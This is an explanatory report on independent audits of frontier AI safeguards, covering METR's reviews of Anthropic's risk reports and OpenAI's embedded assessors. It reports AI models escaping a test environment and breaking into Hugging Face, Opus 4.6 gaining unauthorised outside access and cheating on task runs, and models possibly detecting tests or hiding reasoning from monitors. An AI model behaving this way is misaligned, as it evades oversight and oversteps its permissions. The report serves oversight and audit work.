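# Independent audits of AI safeguards, with and without the power to halt deployment

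## What a safeguard audit is and what can make its findings binding

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use safeguards to keep those models from causing serious harm. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use, restrict access to it, and guard the files that contain it. In a safeguard audit, people outside the developer's management examine whether those safeguards exist, work, and match the developer's claims about them.

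Safeguard auditing is a young practice, and in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Most audits of frontier developers so far have been advisory, so nobody is obliged to act on their findings, even when the auditor publishes them. The companies themselves or governments hold the power to halt, meaning the authority to prevent, suspend or reverse a deployment. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a comparative review of AI companies, the reviewers noted that developers' safety frameworks (their published policies on dangerous capabilities) sometimes lack both genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. A company can commission independent audits without making clear who has the authority to decide what happens in response.

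### Audits, tests and self-assessments

In a safeguard audit, outsiders mainly assess the mitigations meant to keep an AI model from causing harm, such as filters that block dangerous requests. A capability test measures what the model can do. A tester might switch off the model's filters, ask it how to make a controlled substance, and have a chemist grade the answer. The grade indicates how much harm the model could do unguarded, but not whether the filters would have stopped the request or whether the product that customers use has those filters at all. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms assess capabilities first and mitigations second. The developer's own teams carry out both assessments, and third parties may supplement them.

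In a self-assessment, the developer argues its own case. For example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released an internal review alongside the report, as well as a review by METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

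Internal audit is harder to classify. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a unit that examines a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board. An internal auditor might check whether staff followed the company's own release procedure before a launch, or whether anyone overrode a safety committee. Listed companies, banks and public bodies routinely have such units. At frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance of any kind covered company-wide governance. Commitment 8 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves toward such assurance by requiring signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate, but it does not specify who.

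An internal audit function is designed to have unrestricted access to company information all year round, but its independence is limited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that companies sometimes call these units "independent", but judge them not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Outsourcing the work doesn't solve this problem, because the hired firm still answers to the company's board. Consulting outsiders about test design is not an audit either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 per cent for third-party vetting of its test protocols. The developer sought outside input only "as deemed appropriate", and the raters wanted outsiders to validate the protocols, not merely supply information.

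### Incomplete safeguards and incomplete audits

An auditor may finish the work and find the safeguards incomplete, or may be unable to finish for lack of access, time or a workable method. Financial auditors have separate names for these outcomes. Under *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), issued by Ireland's audit supervisor, IAASA, an auditor who has enough evidence and finds misstatements that are both material and pervasive gives an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, and who thinks undetected errors could be both material and pervasive, gives a disclaimer of opinion, which is a statement that the auditor expresses no opinion, with the reasons. If the problem is material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion in either case, stating that the accounts are sound "except for the effects" of a known error or "except for the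 possible effects" of something the auditor could not check.

The same standard sets out what an auditor must do when management restricts an audit already under way. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor informs the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If that fails, the auditor qualifies the opinion. Where the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor instead withdraws from the audit if the law allows it, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts may not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report.

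AI audits have produced both outcomes, though they lack settled terms for them. METR (2026) reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This is an adverse finding about the company's argument, and it does not establish that the danger was high. The other outcome occurred at OpenAI in July and August 2026, when METR and Redwood Research investigated how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. The visit grew from two planned days to six, but the incident was so large that the team still had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often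 unreliable.

An audit's method can fail even when the auditor has generous access. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same task but changed the user's identity in the prompt. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but this no longer happens with newer models. An auditor who tests such a model may therefore be measuring how it behaves towards auditors rather than towards other users.

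Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without justification, and they cite the international version of the financial standard as precedent. The Irish version is milder. Under it, a refusal leads to a qualified opinion, a withdrawal or a disclaimer, and an adverse opinion still requires evidence of an actual misstatement. Drawing an adverse inference from the refusal alone would be a new and harsher rule.

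An unfinished audit blocks a model's release only if the rules require a positive finding first, rather than allowing release unless someone proves a fault. American meat inspection also withholds permission by default. Charnock and colleagues note that a plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present. Developers have less reason to help finish an audit if they can gain from its delay.

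### What can follow from a finding

Seven consequences can follow from an auditor's finding. The table lists them from the weakest to the strongest.

| Consequence | Who acts | Does deployment continue meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | The auditor tells the developer, which decides what to do | Yes |
| Publication | The auditor or developer publishes; customers, investors and legislators may react | Yes |
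| Comply-or-explain duty | The developer carries out each recommendation or states publicly why not | Yes |
| Fines or lawsuits | A regulator, prosecutor or injured party brings a case | Usually, unless a court orders a stop |
| Required fix | A regulator, or the developer's own board, orders a change | Usually, until a deadline passes |
| Suspension or withdrawal | A regulator, a court or the company's leadership takes the model out of use | No, but people have already used it |
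| Refusal of release | A body whose approval the developer needs withholds it | Deployment never begins |

This order ranks consequences by how strongly they bind the developer, but even a weakly binding one can have an effect. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues found no formal procedure in METR's public account for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix the problems the researcher found. Anthropic still fixed one bug, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, within 24 hours. Private advice worked there because the company wanted to act on it. The stronger consequences matter when a fix is expensive or would delay a launch.

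Publication also varies in detail, from a bare statement that a review took place, to a summary, to a full report with evidence. A bare statement may do harm if readers assume that taking part means the audit found no problems. Some agreements could include an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that the review happened. A comply-or-explain duty goes further by requiring the developer to respond publicly to each recommendation. Charnock and colleagues propose a voluntary version, in which developers would publish the recommendations they accept, a timetable, and their reasons for declining the rest.

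For fines and the mechanisms listed after them, the auditor's report is only evidence that someone else must act on. Its effect then depends largely on who receives it. The report might stop at a designated safety executive, go on to the board, or in serious cases reach a government body, and each step brings it closer to someone who can order a change. Requiring an audit does not by itself make the findings binding. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to retain an outside auditor every year, but whether a bad result stops anything is a separate legal question. It is disputed whether auditors should themselves have the power to halt deployment.

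Withdrawal works for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall model files that a company has published for download.

### Timing and internal deployment

How often an auditor examines a model does not depend on how much power the auditor has. A regulator that can withdraw a model may examine it once a year, while an adviser with no powers may work in the developer's office every day.

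An audit before release allows problems to be fixed before the public is exposed to them, but it has to fit into the weeks before a launch, and its findings soon go out of date. Changing a filter threshold or connecting a new tool can make a tested model riskier even if the model itself stays the same. An auditor working alongside development can follow such changes and check that repairs hold, but this takes staff time continuously, and daily contact with the people under review may make the auditor less critical. A yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as lines of responsibility and incident procedures. It suits models less well, since Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 110 days between major model releases, which means three could come out between annual audits.

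An audit's findings can also depend on who sets its date. A developer that chooses the date may pick a time when it expects favorable findings. A fixed schedule removes that choice but gives the developer time to make its safeguards look better before the auditors arrive. Reviews that start after a serious incident or a jump in capability depend on the developer to report the trigger. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but they cause disruption that few companies would accept voluntarily.

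A check made only at public release misses internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that models used internally often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public versions. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, or let a model change code and launch training runs. Internal deployment has no launch date for a regulator to watch and no customers to complain. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, add that competition may lead companies to release less and keep their best systems for internal use, in which case a check at release would miss more of the most capable systems.

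Kwon and Casper found that laws deal with this unevenly. A proposed US federal act, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no enforcement mechanism for a model that never leaves the company. California's and New York's laws cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of its risks, but they don't provide for independent verification. The European Union's rules call for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but let the developer decide what counts as material. Audits don't have to be tied to releases, however. No launch prompted METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window.

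### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits with the same conclusion may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express the difference. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the upper two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Time | Access | Confidence | Cost and readiness |
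|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Finds glaring gaps and capabilities that standard tests bring out; takes company statements largely on trust | $300,000–600,000; feasible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; log samples, safety documents, records of decisions, staff interviews | Repeats some company tests and compares practice with policy; may still miss deliberate deception | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
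| AAL-3, high | Ongoing, over several years | Full access to all models; the right to examine any system, process or decision | Covers the risks of the whole company, with continuous monitoring for undisclosed changes | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Aims to expose active deception, such as a hidden training run | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

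The proposal recommends AAL-1 now as a floor for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 soon for the developers of the most advanced models. AAL-1 is modest, and its sample conclusion resembles the result of a capability test: in three weeks of querying the system, the auditors found no evidence that it could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. By the proposal's own account, some other industries would not call such an exercise an audit. Real engagements don't always match a single level. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic, the length of an AAL-1 audit, but got a closer look at live monitoring systems than that level calls for.

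The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings and don't make those findings binding. An AAL-3 audit could uncover nearly everything without obliging anyone to act on it. An authority could also refuse a release because of an AAL-1 audit, but it would be basing a major decision on statements that nobody had verified.

### Five questions for any audit regime

Five questions bring out how a given arrangement combines independence, access, timing and force.

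1. Who chooses and pays the reviewer? Even where the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor may fear that a harsh report will cost it the next contract or its access.
2. What may the reviewer see and publish? Documents alone are of little use without staff to explain them. As for redactions, the removal of material before publication, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that they would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".
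3. When does the review happen relative to release, and does it reach models that the company uses only internally?
4. What follows if the reviewer finds the safeguards incomplete, and who has the authority to make it happen?
5. What follows if the reviewer cannot complete the review: does the model go out anyway, or does it wait?

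## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Since October 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company states how much catastrophic risk it thinks its models pose. Anthropic shares a confidential version of the report, METR sends questions and writes its own judgment, and Anthropic reads the review before METR publishes it. The arrangement is advisory, and no release has depended on METR's agreement.

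In its early reviews, METR judged separately whether it agreed with a claim, whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, and whether the reasoning held. It also graded each problem as minor, significant or critical. A critical problem was one serious enough to make METR reject the report's main conclusion. The separate judgments matter because METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, while its view of the evidence has become much harsher.

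### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its first risk report on 20 August 2025. Customers had been using Claude Opus 4, the main model it covered, since May, and Opus 4.1 had come out two weeks before the draft. Bowman and colleagues wrote the report as practice for requirements that Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, might later impose. It covered sabotage risk, the danger that a model pursuing unwanted goals of its own contributes to a later catastrophe. The report described nine ways this could happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. The case for low risk relied heavily on the model's weaknesses. Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones.

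For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend), and its internal evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a danger threshold for autonomy. METR also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, but it described these gaps and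 still gave a verdict.

For one item on the checklist, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. A model penalised for suspicious reasoning may learn not to write the suspicious part down, and monitors that read the reasoning would then miss it. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

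METR agreed that the risk was very low and thought the evidence as a whole was rigorous enough to support that conclusion. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that would never appear in its written chain of thought, so the tests might miss it. METR also thought Anthropic had understated how much evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could distort the results. An earlier draft of the review raised 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version raised 12, three of them significant, and some of those were new.

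Anthropic also asked METR to publicly assess its redactions. METR found them justified, but recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted material on capability differences between models. The final report therefore states that METR received an estimate of the increase in computing power, but readers cannot assess that estimate themselves.

### Two reviews of the Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and gave METR the model's sabotage risk report on 11 February. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, a draft of the internal stress-testing review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and found no critical issue. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not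 already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. A review completed before release could not have used that evidence.

METR objected that the alignment tests were weak, because Opus 4.6 might recognise that the scenarios were artificial and because other tests had found misbehaviour that these missed. While measuring how long a task the model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though it did not use identical detection methods for the two models.

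METR's other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noticed in the model's system card, a technical document Anthropic publishes with a release, that three of the 16 had first thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

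In private answers to METR, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about that ability but expected a few more undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then wrote a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covering the revision. METR (2026) published both reviews on 12 March and recommended the first because it covered the report "as originally received". In the pilot, METR had published only its view of the final text, with a footnote counting the issues in an earlier draft. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how sound the company's reasoning was before outsiders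 helped to correct it.

After the revision, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, plus one that private correspondence had already reduced. The first significant issue was that Anthropic had considered mainly reinforcement learning, training by reward, as a source of dangerous goals, when earlier stages of training might also produce them. The second was that it had not said clearly enough what abilities sabotage would require. Most of the dropped issues were faults in the argument that better writing or analysis could fix. METR kept both major objections in the second review. It remained "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding bad goals from the tests, a question that only new experiments could settle.

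METR also recommended changes to Anthropic's practices, such as raising the share of activity monitored in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10 per cent to nearly all. Anthropic could decline these recommendations. It could also veto publication of the review, though METR said it wanted to limit this right to redactions in future. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

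Later events showed that an absence of known incidents can prove little. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's first search for such cases, across about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff came across the relevant transcripts in August while preparing material for METR's review, before METR had reported anything. The incident happened before release, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

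### The automated research section, May 2026

Besides addressing sabotage, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued in one section that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR published its review of that section on 8 May, about three months after Opus 4.6's release. Anthropic gave METR further non-public material for the review, and METR also drew on what it had learned in the previous one.

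This was the section whose evidence METR found inadequate. Anthropic again relied on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". A more basic problem was that Anthropic's argument covered full automation but not the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before taking it over.

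METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. METR again reviewed both the original and a revised text, and its updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) still concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

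### Misalignment in high-stakes settings, October 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. It acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognise tests more often than it believed, and that their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. It also acknowledged that some misbehaviour might appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than expected.

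Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims, which it made with quite different levels of confidence. It thought its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment affecting all their behaviour. If they did have such misalignment, however, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case for low risk therefore depends heavily on the models being either well aligned or not capable enough to do great damage. Anthropic also judged that customers' use of its models was less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use.

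Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment on 20 October, fourteen weeks after the date the report covered. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the confidential version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

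If METR is right, Anthropic's argument loses much of its support from alignment and depends mainly on the models' limitations, which will shrink as the models improve. METR's earlier reviews also relied on such limitations, citing the limited capabilities of Opus 4 in 2025 and Opus 4.6's inability to automate research in May 2026. The agreed rating of "low" in October is therefore weak evidence about the next model's risk, and it does not mean that METR found the safeguards sufficient.

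Jurkovic and colleagues rejected the report as proof but offered a best guess about the risk, whereas a financial auditor would have qualified or disclaimed an opinion. Their guess is more useful to a reader who wants to know how dangerous the models are, but it also lets a company quote the reviewers' agreement and leave out their criticism.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced wider access for outside evaluators. The company could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, mostly to wording, and changed none of its conclusions.

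In the same report, Anthropic disclosed some practices that are relevant to METR's doubts. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to a case where unrestricted, unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. He also notes that the models' written reasoning was repeatedly exposed to grading pressure, the problem METR had found with its checklist a year earlier. At that time, METR recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure of this kind and found it promising that Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models.

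There is also no agreed test for a risk report to pass. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" until companies make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can confirm or refute. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. On this view, METR's verdicts are expert opinions on an immature science, and competent reviewers could disagree.

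### Wider access and heavier redaction

METR's next review was much more extensive. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

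The visit led to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much faster the company was progressing. By Bot Mutiny's account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information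 "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how a public report can differ from the private one. Anthropic's public report in August described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but less than a doubling. The confidential report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the company's overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was not false, but only someone with the private report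 could see how close the estimate was to a doubling.

METR published everything it wanted to in its October review, but it had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. It saw the underlying data for the November review, but outsiders could not check much of its reasoning.

### What the findings changed

In every case the models were already in use when METR published.

| Anthropic's report | Models covered | METR's review | METR on the risk | METR on the case |
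|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4 (released May 2025) and Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 28 October 2025 | Very low | Rigorous enough in total |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) | 12 March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
| February 2026 report, automated research | Opus 4.6 and less capable models | 8 May 2026 | Very low | Inadequate |
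| August 2026 report, misalignment | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 20 October 2026 | Low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| August 2026 report, automated research | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

None of METR's published findings is known to have delayed a release or led Anthropic to withdraw a model. Their clearest effect was on the reports, where Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure, added information and repaired arguments. Effects on practice are harder to trace. METR's opinion of the evidence declined over time, but the reviews are hard to compare because they cover different threats and METR had different access each time. Still, more capable models need stronger arguments, and METR did not find that Anthropic's arguments had kept up.

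METR's accounts of its process for the pilot and the Opus 4.6 report include no step that Anthropic must take if METR disagrees. Anthropic's own policy also does little to bind the company. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the complaint and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defends the change as necessary for flexibility. By August 2026 Anthropic had also changed the policy's provisions on redaction and on the governance and review of risk reports. Without a commitment to stop, Anthropic's leadership still decides what to do when a reviewer finds the assurance inadequate.

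Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for financial auditors.

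The point about authority is hard to dispute. The reviews are better evidence about METR's independence, though that evidence is mixed. METR twice said publicly that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. But it also endorsed the company's risk estimate every time, and when the decisive evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot easily check whether another reviewer would have done the same.

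### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which it made its own assessment and did not have to start from a company's argument. The report assesses the danger of "rogue deployment" at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. In a rogue deployment, AI agents working inside a developer start operating outside its control. METR asked what harmful things the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity.

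The four companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought, and examine non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR (2026) described some of the evidence in a June progress report. METR gave the agents open-ended challenges, including trying to hack METR's own infrastructure. Other tasks required agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they completed some that would take a person weeks. To judge whether agents might attempt harm, METR plotted real incidents by how deceptive the agent had been and how far it had knowingly exceeded the user's instructions.

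METR wrote a private report for each company and a joint public one. In its posts, collected in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR explains that the companies could decide which of their non-public evidence it disclosed but had no other editorial control. This right was narrower than the general veto Anthropic held over the March and October reviews. METR also stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

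Because the review was not tied to a launch, METR could examine any model the companies were using at the time, whether or not they planned to sell it. But the review period ended in mid-March, two months before publication, and the companies were free to start using new models internally in the meantime.

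## OpenAI's embedded assessors and the dispute over their access

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's offices and systems for a set period. METR's stay at Anthropic from August to October 2026 came close to this. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators much wider access. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations, and one of them, Apollo Research, disputes how much OpenAI is letting it examine.

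### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, "We must pace the frontier", in which he offered outside evaluators access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams. "Pacing" here means controlling the speed of AI development without stopping it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as the first step in the company leaders' plan. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's offer by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise followed the disclosure of details about the Hugging Face attack.

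Employees can usually read their colleagues' messages, question anyone, and come across problems that nobody thought to mention. Critics have since judged OpenAI's programme by whether its assessors can do the same.

METR's visit is the best-documented case of deep access at Anthropic, but it began a month before the pledge. Anthropic has also taken on new evaluators. It acknowledged in October that it approves their reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

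OpenAI set out its own plans on 22 September in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the plans rest on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and should name the risks, conditions and assumptions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and must also state what risk remains.

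Ahmad wanted several assessors to divide the safety cases among themselves by expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether OpenAI's teams kept to the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception or the evasion of restrictions. Assessors would also attack the safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning partial knowledge of how the system works, to test whether they withstand jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them) and stop the model from giving real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

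### The case for working inside the company

Outside testers used to receive a model's final version shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because such tests come too late to catch problems during internal use and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. A tester who has only the model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it, or how staff respond to an alarm.

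Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, where the problem arose much too early in development for any test of a final version to catch it. This is a strong argument for starting assessments earlier, but a weaker one that an embedded assessor would have prevented the break-in, because someone would still have had to look at the right records in time and persuade OpenAI to act.

Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It focuses on subversion, a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, published on 1 October, Apollo Research (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

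1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke the model, suggest that it has no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, somebody would detect it.

Each claim needs different evidence. To know what training rewarded, an assessor has to see the training tasks, the grading, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier work that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. Without checkpoints, an assessor might find that preference by testing the finished model but not learn when or how it developed. Checking the claim about internal use requires logs of what models did for OpenAI's staff, which training data cannot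 replace.

### Publication rights and dismissals in October

Two disputes had raised doubts about how freely assessors could work before OpenAI signed any of its November agreements. On 13 October, Radar Digital summarised a Reuters investigation which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had tried to control what independent auditors published. Negotiations over editorial restrictions had continued into October. Both companies said they needed to protect trade secrets. OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information, while Anthropic acknowledged that it approved new evaluators' reports.

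Companies need to keep some information secret, since a full account of how they train their models would help their competitors. But a right to remove trade secrets is much narrower than a right to approve the report, which lets a company hold back an embarrassing conclusion that contains no secret. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR had given companies control only over their non-public information.

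The other dispute concerned OpenAI's own staff. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Of the three, Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also taken part in it, and Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

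In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that the company had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They denied being the source of a leak to the press. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed. They told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

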